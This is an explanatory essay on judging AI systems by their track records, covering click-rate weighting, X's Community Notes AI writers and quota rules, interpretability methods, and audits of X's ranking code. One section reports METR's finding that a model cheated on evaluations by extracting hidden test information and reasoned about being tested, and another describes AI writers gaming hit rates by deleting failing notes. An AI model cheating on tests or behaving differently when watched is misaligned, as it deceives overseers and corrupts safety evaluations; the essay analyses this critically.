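In this example, dividing 20 clicks by 100 showings gives the same answer. The weights matter when the engine shows B more often to some readers than to others. Suppose B is an article about roses, and 500 of the 1,000 visits come from gardeners. The engine shows them B half the time, and they click on 100 of 250 showings. It shows B to everyone else one time in ten, and they click on 5 of 50. The overall click rate is 105 out of 300, or 35 percent, which is too high because gardeners received most of the showings. Weighting gives (100/0.5 + 5/0.1) / 1,000, or 25 percent, which is correct for this audience because half would click 40 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent.

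The method works because the probabilities cancel. If an item appears with probability p and readers click it at rate c when shown it, a visit produces a click on it with probability p × c. Dividing each click by p makes the average per visit equal to c, the rate the analyst wanted to know.

If p is zero, the weighting cannot work, because an item the engine never shows produces no clicks to weight. The sum is zero and the record is the same whether every reader would have loved the item or none would, and more visits will not help. This is a serious limitation for an engine that always shows its top choice, because every other item has a probability of zero. The gap is even larger for an engine that writes text, since it will never publish most of the sentences it could write.

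Very small probabilities cause a milder version of the problem. If the engine shows an item on one visit in 1,000, then 1,000 visits will typically include a single showing. The estimate will be 100 percent if that reader clicks and zero otherwise. Analysts can fill such gaps by assuming that an item will do as well as similar ones, but they must decide which items are similar, as with any reference class. The engine can also show more items at random. That does little harm in a bookshop, but a newspaper could not justify publishing doubtful claims at random to find out how readers respond.

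Even with ample random data, the method only estimates how often readers would click, so it has all the faults of clicks as a proxy. It also assumes that readers who saw B on every visit would respond like those who saw it on one visit in ten, but they might tire of it or come to like it more.

### Systems that act on the scorer

An engine that maximises clicks has to get them from readers, but some AI systems can raise their scores by interfering with the test. The best-documented recent case comes from METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR gives a model software tasks and estimates its 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

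GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests METR would use to mark the work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon three times, treating these attempts differently each time.

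| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The estimate thus changed more than twentyfold even though the model's behavior was the same. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measure of the model's ability. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors on software and research tasks, but it based that conclusion on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. METR's usual rule also works only for cheating that somebody detects, since undetected cheating counts as a success.

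METR also observed that the model was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. If a system can tell when it is being tested, its test results may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Suppose an engine writes a harmful note 1 percent of the time in ordinary use but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, 1,000 tests will produce about one harmful note, which suggests a rate of 0.1 percent. If it recognises every test, they will produce none. The rule of three would then put the rate below 0.3 percent, and more tests would only make this wrong estimate look more certain.

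Detecting a test does not require much intelligence. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution during the test. Regulators found out after researchers measured the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

A cleaner record can be a reason for concern. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI's monitoring caught it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If later models showed much less misconduct, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. METR says an outside group can't rule this out with pre-release tests, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

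This evidence comes from AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, rather than from recommendation engines. A model that only assigns a number to each article cannot open a file of test answers. The findings are more relevant to engines built on the same kind of language model as those agents, especially if the engines can search the web or run code. A publisher can make tests harder to recognise by having someone check a random sample of the notes the engine has already written for readers.

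## Publishing rights earned by score: AI writers on Community Notes

On X's Community Notes, an AI writer's scores determine whether it may write notes on other people's posts and how many it may write each day. The company started Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers correct or explain posts they consider misleading in short notes with links to sources. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays a note beneath the post only if its ratings meet certain conditions. In July 2025, X invited developers to connect AI writers. According to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*, the company said these writers would have to earn the ability to write notes and "can gain and lose capabilities over time".

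The AI writers on Community Notes are probably the fullest practical test so far of the argument from the record. They use large language models, so nobody can fully explain why they produce a particular sentence, but X releases the notes and ratings, so outsiders can check the results. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, September 2026) gives the formula X uses to set each writer's allowance. All six authors work on Community Notes for SpaceXAI, which operates it. But a writer's record earns it only the right to propose notes. Raters judge each note separately, and their ratings determine whether the public sees it.

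### How the bridging algorithm chooses notes

If X counted votes, the larger political camp could decide which notes appear. It uses a bridging algorithm instead, which selects a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Raters mark a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The algorithm then treats each rating as a sum:

rating ≈ baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

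The algorithm searches for the values that bring these sums closest to the actual ratings, a technique called matrix factorisation. It infers raters' viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without any input about their politics. But Li and Bakker (2026) note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the resulting numbers closely follow political ideology, with negative numbers for the left and positive ones for the right.

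Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 have a viewpoint of +1.

| | Found helpful by the 80 | Found helpful by the 20 | Overall approval | Predicted rating at viewpoint 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.5 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.7 |

Note A would win a vote, but note B has the higher helpfulness score if we ignore differences in how generous raters are. Note A's ratings fall in a straight line from 1 on the left to 0 on the right, so a rater in the middle would give it 0.5. Raters anywhere from left to right would give note B 0.7.

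The algorithm also pulls every score towards zero, and this affects notes with few ratings the most. If a note's n ratings are on average d higher than the other terms predict, and the pull has strength k, the estimated helpfulness h is the value that minimises

n(d − h)² + kh²

which gives h = d × n/(n + k). If k were 5, a note with five ratings would get half of d, and a note with 45 would get nine tenths of it. The full algorithm is more complicated, but the practical effect is similar. Miller and colleagues report that a note generally needs at least ten ratings to reach helpful status and at least five to reach unhelpful status.

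All other notes stay in a queue labelled "needs more ratings", which the general public does not see. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute think tank, points out that some of these notes already have dozens of ratings, most of them favourable, but the favourable ratings come from one side of politics.

Helpful status shows that people with different views agree a note is helpful, which is only a proxy for accuracy, though it may be quite a good one. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97 percent of them entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes before X allowed AI writers.

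### The entry test and the feeds

A new AI writer starts with practice notes that no volunteer rates, and its latest 50 must pass three automatic checks. At least 95 percent (48 notes) must have working links, and at least 98 percent (49 notes) must pass a classifier that flags harassment and abuse. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model trained on past ratings. It predicts whether people will find a note helpful, based on whether the note addresses the post's claims without offering an opinion. At least 15 of the 50 notes must score above the 20th percentile of past helpful notes, and no more than 15 may score below the 5th percentile.

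None of these checks tests whether a note is true. A working link can lead to a page that contradicts the note. The test isn't very selective. Of the 65 accounts that began it, 13 never submitted 50 notes, and only five of the other 52 failed. Fifty notes are also too few to reveal rare faults, since by the rule of three, 50 notes without a harmful one are compatible with a harm rate of 6 percent. An easy test is defensible here because passing it only lets a writer show its notes to raters.

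X then supplies posts to the writers in four feeds. Users can ask for a note on a post or signal doubt indirectly, for instance by asking X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true. A post needs more of these signals to reach the smaller feeds.

| Feed | Posts a day | Median age of a post | What a writer needs for access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 10 hours | A pass in the entry test |
| Large | 2,308 | 10 hours | 100 notes written, a hit rate of at least 5%, and at most 10% of notes unhelpful |
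| XL | 6,489 | 9 hours | The same |
| XXL | 24,389 | 3 hours | The same, plus at least 100 more helpful than unhelpful notes in the last 90 days |

Writers with good records get access to larger feeds, where posts are newer but harder to handle because a smaller proportion of them need a note. A writer's hit rate on posts that many users have questioned may therefore be a poor guide to its performance in the XXL feed. X limits the harm by continuing to score writers after promoting them.

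### How the score sets the quota

The hit rate is the number of helpful notes minus the number of unhelpful ones, divided by all notes, including undecided ones:

hit rate = (helpful − unhelpful) / (helpful + unhelpful + undecided)

A writer with 15 helpful notes, three unhelpful and 82 undecided has a hit rate of 12 percent. X calculates the rate over the last 100 notes and over the last 14 days and uses whichever is higher. The 14-day version omits undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that choosing posts few people see doesn't lower a writer's rate.

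The daily quota rises faster as the hit rate improves. Between 10 and 15 percent, the formula is

quota = 50 + 3,000 × (hit rate − 0.10)

so a hit rate of 12 percent gives 50 + 3,000 × 0.02, or 110 notes a day.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed a day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 12% | 110 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

On comparable notes, human writers average 10.4 percent rated helpful and 9.0 percent rated unhelpful, which gives a hit rate (the difference between the two) of 1.4 percent. The formula would allow an AI writer with that record only the minimum of five notes a day. To prevent sudden growth, X also caps the quota at five times the writer's daily average over the last 30 days. Young, who built one of the early AI writers, explained in *World's First AI Community Note* that its posting was limited because it had not yet written many good notes.

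Two emergency rules override the hit rate. A writer's quota drops to 5 if three of its last five verdicts are unhelpful, and to 2 if eight of its last ten are. For the writer with 15 helpful notes and three unhelpful ones, one verdict in six is unhelpful. If its verdicts are independent, three of the last five would be unhelpful by chance about 3.5 percent of the time, but eight of the last ten only about twice in 100,000, so a good writer will hardly ever trigger the harsher rule by chance.

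These rules handle updates sensibly, because a writer can't rely for long on an older version's record if the new version gets unhelpful verdicts. They are slower to respond when a writer's notes become irrelevant. Suppose a faulty update makes the notes so dull that hardly anyone rates them. The notes receive no verdicts, so the emergency rules don't apply and the notes don't count toward the 14-day rate. A writer with a 20 percent hit rate before the update could keep its quota of 500 for nearly two weeks.

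### Deleting a note before its verdict

AI writers can also delete notes they have submitted, and X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, does so routinely. It checks the ratings of its pending notes every minute. Once a note has three ratings, a statistical model estimates how likely it is to be judged helpful, and the writer deletes it if the chance is too low. A note generally needs five ratings before it can be judged unhelpful, so the writer can delete a bad note before that happens.

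Miller and colleagues recommend deletion because it saves raters' time. A deleted note still counts toward the total used for the hit rate, so the writer can't erase it completely. But the formula subtracts only notes with an unhelpful verdict, and Miller and colleagues don't calculate how this affects the quota. The following example applies their formula to invented counts. It leaves out the emergency rules and the cap on growth, and assumes that every undecided note has at least ten ratings.

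| Of 100 notes | Without deletion | With deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 15 | 15 |
| Unhelpful | 10 | 0 |
| Deleted before a verdict | 0 | 10 |
| Undecided | 75 | 75 |
| Hit rate | 5% | 15% |
| Daily quota | 15 | At least 200 |

If the 14-day rate leaves out deleted notes with fewer than ten ratings, the hit rate would be 15/90, or 16.7 percent, and the quota would be even higher, at 300.

Deletion lets the writer publish at least 13 times as many proposals, although the public sees the same 15 notes and the drafts are no better. It also protects the writer from the emergency rules. Without deletion, four in ten verdicts are unhelpful, so at any moment there is roughly a 32 percent chance that at least three of the last five were unhelpful, which would cut the quota to 5.

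Withdrawing a failing note shows some ability to predict which notes will succeed, and X could argue that the quota is supposed to reward this ability. But the writer makes the prediction after seeing raters' first reactions, so the score no longer measures how well it chose the post or wrote the note, a mild case of Goodhart's law. In their own evaluation, Miller and colleagues count a deleted note as a low-quality outcome, like an unhelpful one. If the quota formula did the same, the hit rate would stay at 5 percent, but writers would have less reason to spare raters by withdrawing failing notes. Counting each deletion as half an unhelpful verdict would give a hit rate of 10 percent and a quota of 50, which seems a reasonable compromise.

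Not every writer can exploit this, because X provides live ratings only to writers with at least 100 more helpful than unhelpful notes in the last 90 days. A writer limited to 15 notes a day by a 5 percent hit rate would write 1,350 notes in that time and have a surplus of about 67, too few to qualify. Writers that already had a good record are best placed to benefit, and deletion could hide a later rise in their bad drafts.

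### AI and human notes compared

Purnell analysed 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0 percent of the notes by AI writers and 8.9 percent of those by people. Among notes that received a verdict, raters found 88.8 percent of the AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5 percent of the human ones.

These figures compare notes on different posts, because AI writers received posts that users had already flagged, while people could write about anything. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, and X displayed 18.02 percent of the human notes in their sample, almost exactly the AI rate in Purnell's data. So the choice of posts might explain much, perhaps all, of the gap Purnell found.

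Li and Bakker, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. X displayed 13.07 percent of the AI notes, a smaller share than for the human notes. But the AI notes tended to arrive later, because the writer had to wait for users to flag a post. The AI notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

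To correct for this, Li and Bakker first compared individual ratings. On the scale from 0 to 1, raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. The advantage shrank towards both extremes, more steeply on the right. They then recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, though there was no significant difference in how many would have become helpful. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, 71.0 percent of the comparisons were ties, the AI note won 15.8 percent and the human note won 13.2 percent. Raters slightly preferred the notes of this particular AI writer.

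Miller and colleagues studied the Community Writer over four weeks in June 2026. It produced 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those that X displayed, while using 22 percent of the ratings. These figures come from the people who built the writer and run the scheme, and who acknowledge that they did not control for the feeds that different AI writers used.

The Community Writer's success rate was lower than one might have expected from Purnell's figures. X displayed its notes on 7.9 to 10.5 percent of the posts it wrote about, depending on the feed, about half the rate for AI notes in the earlier period. The comparison is rough, because the Community Writer deletes many notes and works through larger feeds than most of its rivals. But it shows why it is hard to predict future success from a past record when the writers, the posts and the volume of notes are all changing.

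The change in volume also explains why estimates of AI's share of Community Notes differ widely. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) includes a count by researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, and the news site Indicator published another in May 2026.

| Source | Period | AI writers counted | Share of notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJR | Autumn 2025 | Eight accounts | 5–10% of displayed notes |
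| Purnell | September 2025 to March 2026 | 24 accounts | 7.4% of written notes, 13.9% of displayed notes |
| Indicator | First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight accounts | 50.3% of displayed notes |
| Miller and colleagues | 2–29 June 2026 | The Community Writer alone | 41% of proposed notes, 52% of displayed notes |

Purnell's figures are averages over a period in which the monthly AI share of written notes rose from 0.2 percent to 12.7 percent. A study's figures also depend on whether it counts the notes writers propose or the notes X displays.

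Combining AI with human advice has been less successful so far. In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which an AI model drafts and revises in response to volunteers' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,146 versions of these notes. The suggestions made the notes more helpful, especially when they challenged a draft's main claim, yet X displayed collaborative notes less often than notes by people or AI alone. The main obstacle was that too few people took part. Collaborative notes also mostly dealt with posts that had attracted no other notes, which may have been harder cases.

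### Harmless topics and unnecessary notes

The hit rate rewards writers for choosing subjects on which raters agree. Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several election cycles, built an AI writer to correct false claims about the 2026 American midterm elections. It soon began writing about health too, because it needed more successful notes to increase its output. Its notes on innocuous questions, such as what causes body odour, did well, but notes saying that COVID vaccines are safe or that ivermectin does not cure cancer got a hostile reception.

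Suppose an AI writer's notes have a hit rate of 2 percent on elections and 20 percent on harmless topics. If it covers only elections, it may write six notes a day. If it divides its notes equally between the two, its hit rate is 11 percent and its quota is 80, so it can write 40 notes a day about elections. Covering harmless topics can therefore let a writer produce more notes on difficult ones. But a writer that drops elections altogether gets the full quota of 500, and a developer who cares only about the quota will do that.

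AI writers also correct posts that need no correction. Li and Bakker found that when raters judged a note less than fully helpful, they marked it "not needed" 36.6 percent of the time for AI notes and 25.7 percent for human notes. Their AI writer often mistook jokes, satire and personal opinions for factual claims. Purnell also found that raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary. An accurate but unnecessary note does readers little harm if raters stop it, but it uses up ratings that another note needed.

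Developers have tried to prevent this. Young's writer checked whether a post was sarcastic before submitting a note, and the Community Writer can skip a post without writing one. It also compares each draft with its 100 most recent helpful notes and its 100 most recent failures. In June, its filters let through only 11.7 percent of the XXL feed posts for which it had drafted a note.

Such selectiveness also excludes posts that could have received a helpful note. The unfiltered XXL feed contained 73.4 percent of the posts on which a human note had become helpful. A model that predicts which posts are worth the effort reduced this to 55.8 percent, so it discarded nearly a quarter of such posts in the feed. The hit rate doesn't reflect these losses, because it counts only notes that a writer submits.

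### Concentration in a few writers

According to Indicator, by November 2025 an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle had written more helpful notes over the preceding weeks than any other contributor. Of its 1,143 notes, 174 (15 percent) were helpful, compared with 105 of 443 (24 percent) for the leading human. In May 2026, when eight AI writers produced half of all displayed notes, Indicator argued that fact-checking was passing from a community to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. It added that the AI writers' topics and languages reflected biases in how they were set up.

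Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, replied that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", citing the growing number that appear on X. He has a point, since every displayed note has satisfied raters with different views. But the number also grows when AI writers propose more notes, and raters can only choose among the notes they see.

Miller and colleagues later revealed that the largest AI writer, the Community Writer, is X's own. They say that it takes the same entry test, follows the same quota rules and uses the same public interface as its rivals. Even so, X sets the rules and now writes most of the notes that succeed under them. The quota also limits concentration less than it seems to, because it apparently applies to each account and the Community Writer has several. Miller and colleagues' figures for each feed add up to about 40,000 submissions in 28 days, or 1,430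 a day, which would require at least three accounts with the maximum daily quota of 500.

It is less clear whether AI writers are driving people out. In June, 42 percent of posts with a helpful note had notes only from AI. Miller and colleagues infer that volunteers saw the AI note and felt no need to write another, but some volunteers may never have seen the post. Purnell found that people wrote between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month throughout his study, and he saw no sign that AI was displacing them, but his data end in March, before AI writers produced half of the displayed notes. If people do stop writing, a fault in one company's AI writer will matter more, just as a fault in a recommendation engine matters more when ten newspapers share it.

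### Election falsehoods without a note

On 19 October 2026 NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, reviewed 189 posts on X that spread false claims about the coming midterm elections. By the next day, 13 had a note and 176, or 93.1 percent, did not. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that one post without a note had been up for more than seven months. Elon Musk, X's owner, had advanced four of the false claims on his own account, and none of his posts carried a note. X did not respond to NewsGuard or the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*.

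NewsGuard's count doesn't show whether writers failed to propose notes or raters failed to agree on them. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes an earlier case, a false rumour in June 2026 that officials were rigging the vote count against a candidate, Spencer Pratt. County records contradicted the rumour, the Associated Press explained the changing figures on its website, and a federal prosecutor looked into it and found nothing. People and AI writers both proposed corrections, but X displayed none of them because the raters reached no consensus.

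The problem predates the AI writers. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about that year's American elections and found that X had not displayed accurate notes on 209 of them (Fortune, 2024). The two samples differ too much to show whether coverage has since worsened, but they do suggest that more notes cannot solve the problem if raters won't agree on them.

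A writer can have an excellent hit rate while false posts go uncorrected, because it loses nothing when a false post has no note, and its score falls if it tries to correct the post and raters split along party lines. The fourth premise, that the score measures what matters, is therefore weakest on partisan subjects, where a correction might matter most. X could measure coverage separately, for example by having fact-checkers draw a random sample of misleading posts on each subject and counting how many have an accurate note.

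### The right to propose and the decision to show

An AI writer's notes appear on X only after raters approve them, however good the writer's record. Researchers at the Tow Center found two AI notes that failed to account for Donald Trump's second term, including one that called him a private citizen. Raters kept both from appearing.

An AI writer that can only propose notes can still do harm, because volunteers see the notes before anyone approves them. In October 2025 Zesty Walnut Grackle, then the most successful AI writer, drafted a note falsely claiming that a new television clip of a large protest in Boston dated from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. X could reduce this risk by making unapproved notes harder to mistake for approved ones, though it could not stop people from copying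 the text.

Raters can also misjudge notes, and people sometimes try to manipulate the ratings. CJR describes an account that asked its more than 160,000 Telegram followers to vote down a displayed note correcting it. The note lost its helpful status about a day later, though the followers' votes may not have been the cause. The Tow Center found at least 20 similar appeals by that Telegram channel and one other.

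Hit rates could not justify letting the best AI writers skip the raters, though X may be tempted to allow it if they continue to do well. A writer earns the maximum quota with a hit rate of 20 percent, which means raters approved only one in five of the notes that count. Many of the others may be accurate, since most just lack ratings or support from both sides. But nobody has established that they are, and without the raters all of them would appear.

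## What inspecting the model adds to a record

Raters on Community Notes judge each note without knowing how the AI writer produced it, and the writer's hit rate summarises their verdicts. An auditor who can examine the model may also learn whether it has succeeded for reasons that apply to new cases, and whether it has a fault that no past case has triggered. The best-known models that succeeded for the wrong reasons come from medicine.

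### Asthma patients and hospital X-rays

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another model, trained on the same data, consisted of rules that people could read, and one rule was that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which helped them so much that they died less often than other patients. If doctors had used the rule to send such patients home, the patients would have lost the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

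In a 2015 account of the case, Rich Caruana and colleagues explained that the researchers decided against using the neural network on patients. It had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could read it to find out what else it had learned. Nobody could have detected this from its scores. Suppose 5 percent of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20 percent would die without it. If all the past patients received intensive care, a model that predicts 5 percent is accurate on the whole record, but its prediction is wrong by a factor of four once hospitals act on it by withholding that care.

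Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on pneumonia data. It adds up separate scores for each factor, such as age or asthma, and for some pairs of factors, so a doctor can see the score for asthma and correct it. The model was about as accurate as the opaque methods they compared it with, which supports Rudin's case for readable models.

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found a similar fault in neural networks that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. About 34 percent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking the images by hospital alone scored 0.86, where guessing scores 0.5. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data. The researchers also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it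 was right more than 99.9 percent of the time. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image.

Researchers found the asthma rule by reading a model, but they found the X-ray fault by testing the networks on new cases, so an auditor doesn't always need to inspect a model to find its faults. She does need some idea of which new cases to collect, because nobody can test a model on every hospital, subject and kind of reader. Inspection can help by suggesting which cases to test.

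### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Feature attribution, the most common way to inspect a single prediction, assigns each input a share of the credit. The simplest method is to remove one input at a time and see how far the prediction falls. Suppose an engine gives an article headed "Royal wedding" a 30 percent chance of a click, and would give it 10 percent with both words removed. The table shows the predictions of two invented engines.

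| Words in the headline | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| "Royal" only | 10% | 30% |
| "Wedding" only | 10% | 30% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |

Engine A needs both words, so removing just one lowers its prediction by 20 points. The two words then seem to contribute 40 points in total, twice the actual difference. Engine B needs at least one of the words, so removing just one has no effect, and neither seems to contribute anything.

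Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by averaging each word's contribution over every order in which the words can be added. In engine A, "royal" adds nothing if it comes first and 20 points if it comes second, an average of 10. In engine B those two figures are reversed, so the average is also 10. Each word therefore gets 10 points in both engines, and the shares add up to the 20 points to be explained.

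But the two engines now have identical attributions, although they behave differently. An editor who saw only the attributions could not tell whether dropping "royal" would lose the headline 20 points or none. To find out, she would have to change the headline and run the engine again.

Attribution also covers only the engine's inputs and outputs. According to *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026), such methods help explain individual predictions but typically do not reveal what the engine's internal numbers mean.

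### Sparse autoencoders and internal changes

A neural network turns each article or reader into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and bases its predictions on that list. People can rarely tell what an individual number means, partly because the network can represent more subjects than the list has numbers. Suppose an engine has two numbers for three subjects. It could represent cooking as (1, 0), crime as (−0.5, 0.87) and chess as (−0.5, −0.87), three arrows pointing as far apart as possible. An article whose first number is −0.5 could then equally well be about crime or chess.

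A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an embedding as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. *Opening the Black Box* (2025) applies one to popularity bias, the tendency of recommendation engines to favour already popular items.

1. Subtract a learned offset b from the embedding x, and measure how strongly the result points in each of N learned directions. N is larger than the number of entries in x.
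2. Replace negative strengths with zero and keep only the K largest, where K is smaller than the number of entries in x. Call the resulting list a.
3. Rebuild the embedding from the directions that remain, using x̂ = Wa + b, where the columns of W are directions.
4. During training, adjust the directions and the offset so that the squared difference between x and x̂ is small across many embeddings.

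Suppose the autoencoder in the example has learned the three subject arrows as its directions, with K equal to 1 and no offset. An article about crime has a strength of −0.5 for cooking, 1 for crime and −0.5 for chess. The negative values become zero, so only the crime unit is active, and the rebuilt embedding matches the original. A researcher can label this unit by reading the articles that activate it most strongly.

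The label is still a guess about how the engine uses the unit. To test it, the researcher sets the unit to zero, rebuilds the embedding, passes it through the rest of the engine and compares the recommendations with the originals. If the crime novels disappear and the cookery books stay, the engine was using the unit to recommend the crime novels. If nothing changes, the engine may have ignored the unit, or it may have a second way to produce the same result, as engine B had with its two words.

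Klenitskiy and Gusev (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a network that recommends the next item from a person's history. The autoencoder's directions were easier to interpret than the network's original numbers, and developers could adjust the recommendations by changing them. Interest in such methods is also growing among language model researchers. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *From Interpretability to Control*, counted 13 papers on explainability at one annual workshop in 2026, up from two the year before, and attributed the rise to sparse autoencoders and similar techniques.

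Readable directions and adjustable recommendations are useful to a developer, but they are weaker evidence that an auditor would find a fault she was not looking for. A more direct test would be to plant a fault in an engine and compare auditors who had the autoencoder with auditors who had only the engine's scores.

### Reading X's ranking code

Publishing an engine's code seems a simpler way to open it to inspection, and X has gone further than most companies in doing so. In January 2026 Elon Musk promised to publish all the code that determines which posts X recommends, and to update it every four weeks with notes on the changes (quoted in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*). The first release followed on 20 January.

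The system's core is Phoenix, a neural network adapted from the language model Grok-1. In the documentation for its May update, X (2026) states that it has removed every hand-made feature and most rules of thumb, and that Phoenix does "all the heavy lifting". For each post, Phoenix predicts how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions, such as liking the post, replying to it or blocking its author. The system then combines the predictions:

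score = sum of (weight of action × probability of action)

Unwelcome actions, such as blocking, have negative weights. On 13 August X published the actual weights. Copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as a like, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026).

Suppose Phoenix predicts a 10 percent chance that Ana will like post A and a 0.1 percent chance that she will copy its link. The figures for post B are 4 percent and 0.4 percent. If a like counts as 1 and a copied link as 40, and we ignore the other actions, A scores 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14 and B scores 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. The published formula explains why B ranks above A given these predictions, but not why the predicted chance of Ana copying the link is four times as high for B. That depends on the network's learned weights, which nobody can read.

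X's August release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger. X's Keith Coleman said in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* that outsiders could run the ranker. Running it is more useful to an auditor than reading a printout, because she can change an input and see what happens. But the version of Phoenix that X packaged in May was a two-layer miniature. It shows how the parts fit together, though it may rank particular posts differently from the model that serves X's users.

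Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X's August release also leaves out the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, because X feared that spammers would learn to evade them. The concern is reasonable, but the omission means outsiders can't examine some of the decisions that authors are most likely to dispute. X partly made up for this with a pilot that lets some users see which labels it has applied to their accounts and posts.

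### An audit of X's older code

In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how much an auditor can learn from published code. They examined X's older public code, as updated in 2025, about 615,000 lines in all. Starting from the finished timeline, they traced each decision back to the component that produced it, then sorted the components into four tiers.

| Tier | What an auditor can see | Example |
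|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The rule and its values | Posts older than 48 hours drop out |
| Parameter-dependent | The rule, without the values X uses | Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow lose part of their score |
| Interface only | The request to another system and the kind of answer it returns | The ranking model |
| Opaque | A name | A list of "evergreen" posts that get extra routes to readers |

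Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, where the code depended on something X had not published. Most of the important decisions were in the less visible tiers. For example, the code contained 30 ranking weights, all set to zero by default, so readers could see which actions X could reward but not which ones it did. The August 2026 release of the newer system filled this kind of gap.

Bekavac and Mayer's findings on paid verification show why a learned model is harder to audit than a written rule. In 2023, X's code multiplied the score of a post by a subscriber with a blue checkmark by four for followers and by two for everyone else. In the 2025 code, these multipliers are gone or no longer run. X may still favour subscribers, because the 2025 code passes each author's verification status to the ranking model, which may raise or lower the score by an amount that nobody can read from the code.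 Bekavac and Mayer suggest testing for this by scoring matched posts twice, changing only the verification status.

Old code can also mislead auditors. The 2025 release contained 36 references to settings that no longer existed, all in files that the current system never used. An auditor who had not checked which parts were active could have reported favouritism that had already ended.

Even complete code would not show whether X runs it. In July 2026 Musk promised to publish the company's whole codebase after a security review and to invite outsiders to verify that the running system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). External researchers reviewed the August code before its release, but reading code doesn't verify what runs on the company's servers.

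### Why an inspection can miss a fault

Inspecting the network itself avoids some of these problems, but the methods capture only part of what it does. In the example with three subjects, an article about a murdered chef might have the embedding (0.5, 0.87), halfway between cooking and crime. The autoencoder can keep only one unit active. If it keeps the cooking unit, it rebuilds the embedding as (0.5, 0) and loses three quarters of its squared length. A researcher would then see that the engine represents the article as being about cooking, but miss that it also represents it as being about crime.

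The autoencoder is most likely to miss rare subjects, because training minimises the average error. If a pattern appears in one article in 100,000, missing it completely may hardly affect the average, so training does little to make the autoencoder give it a unit. But rare patterns are also the ones that a track record is least likely to cover.

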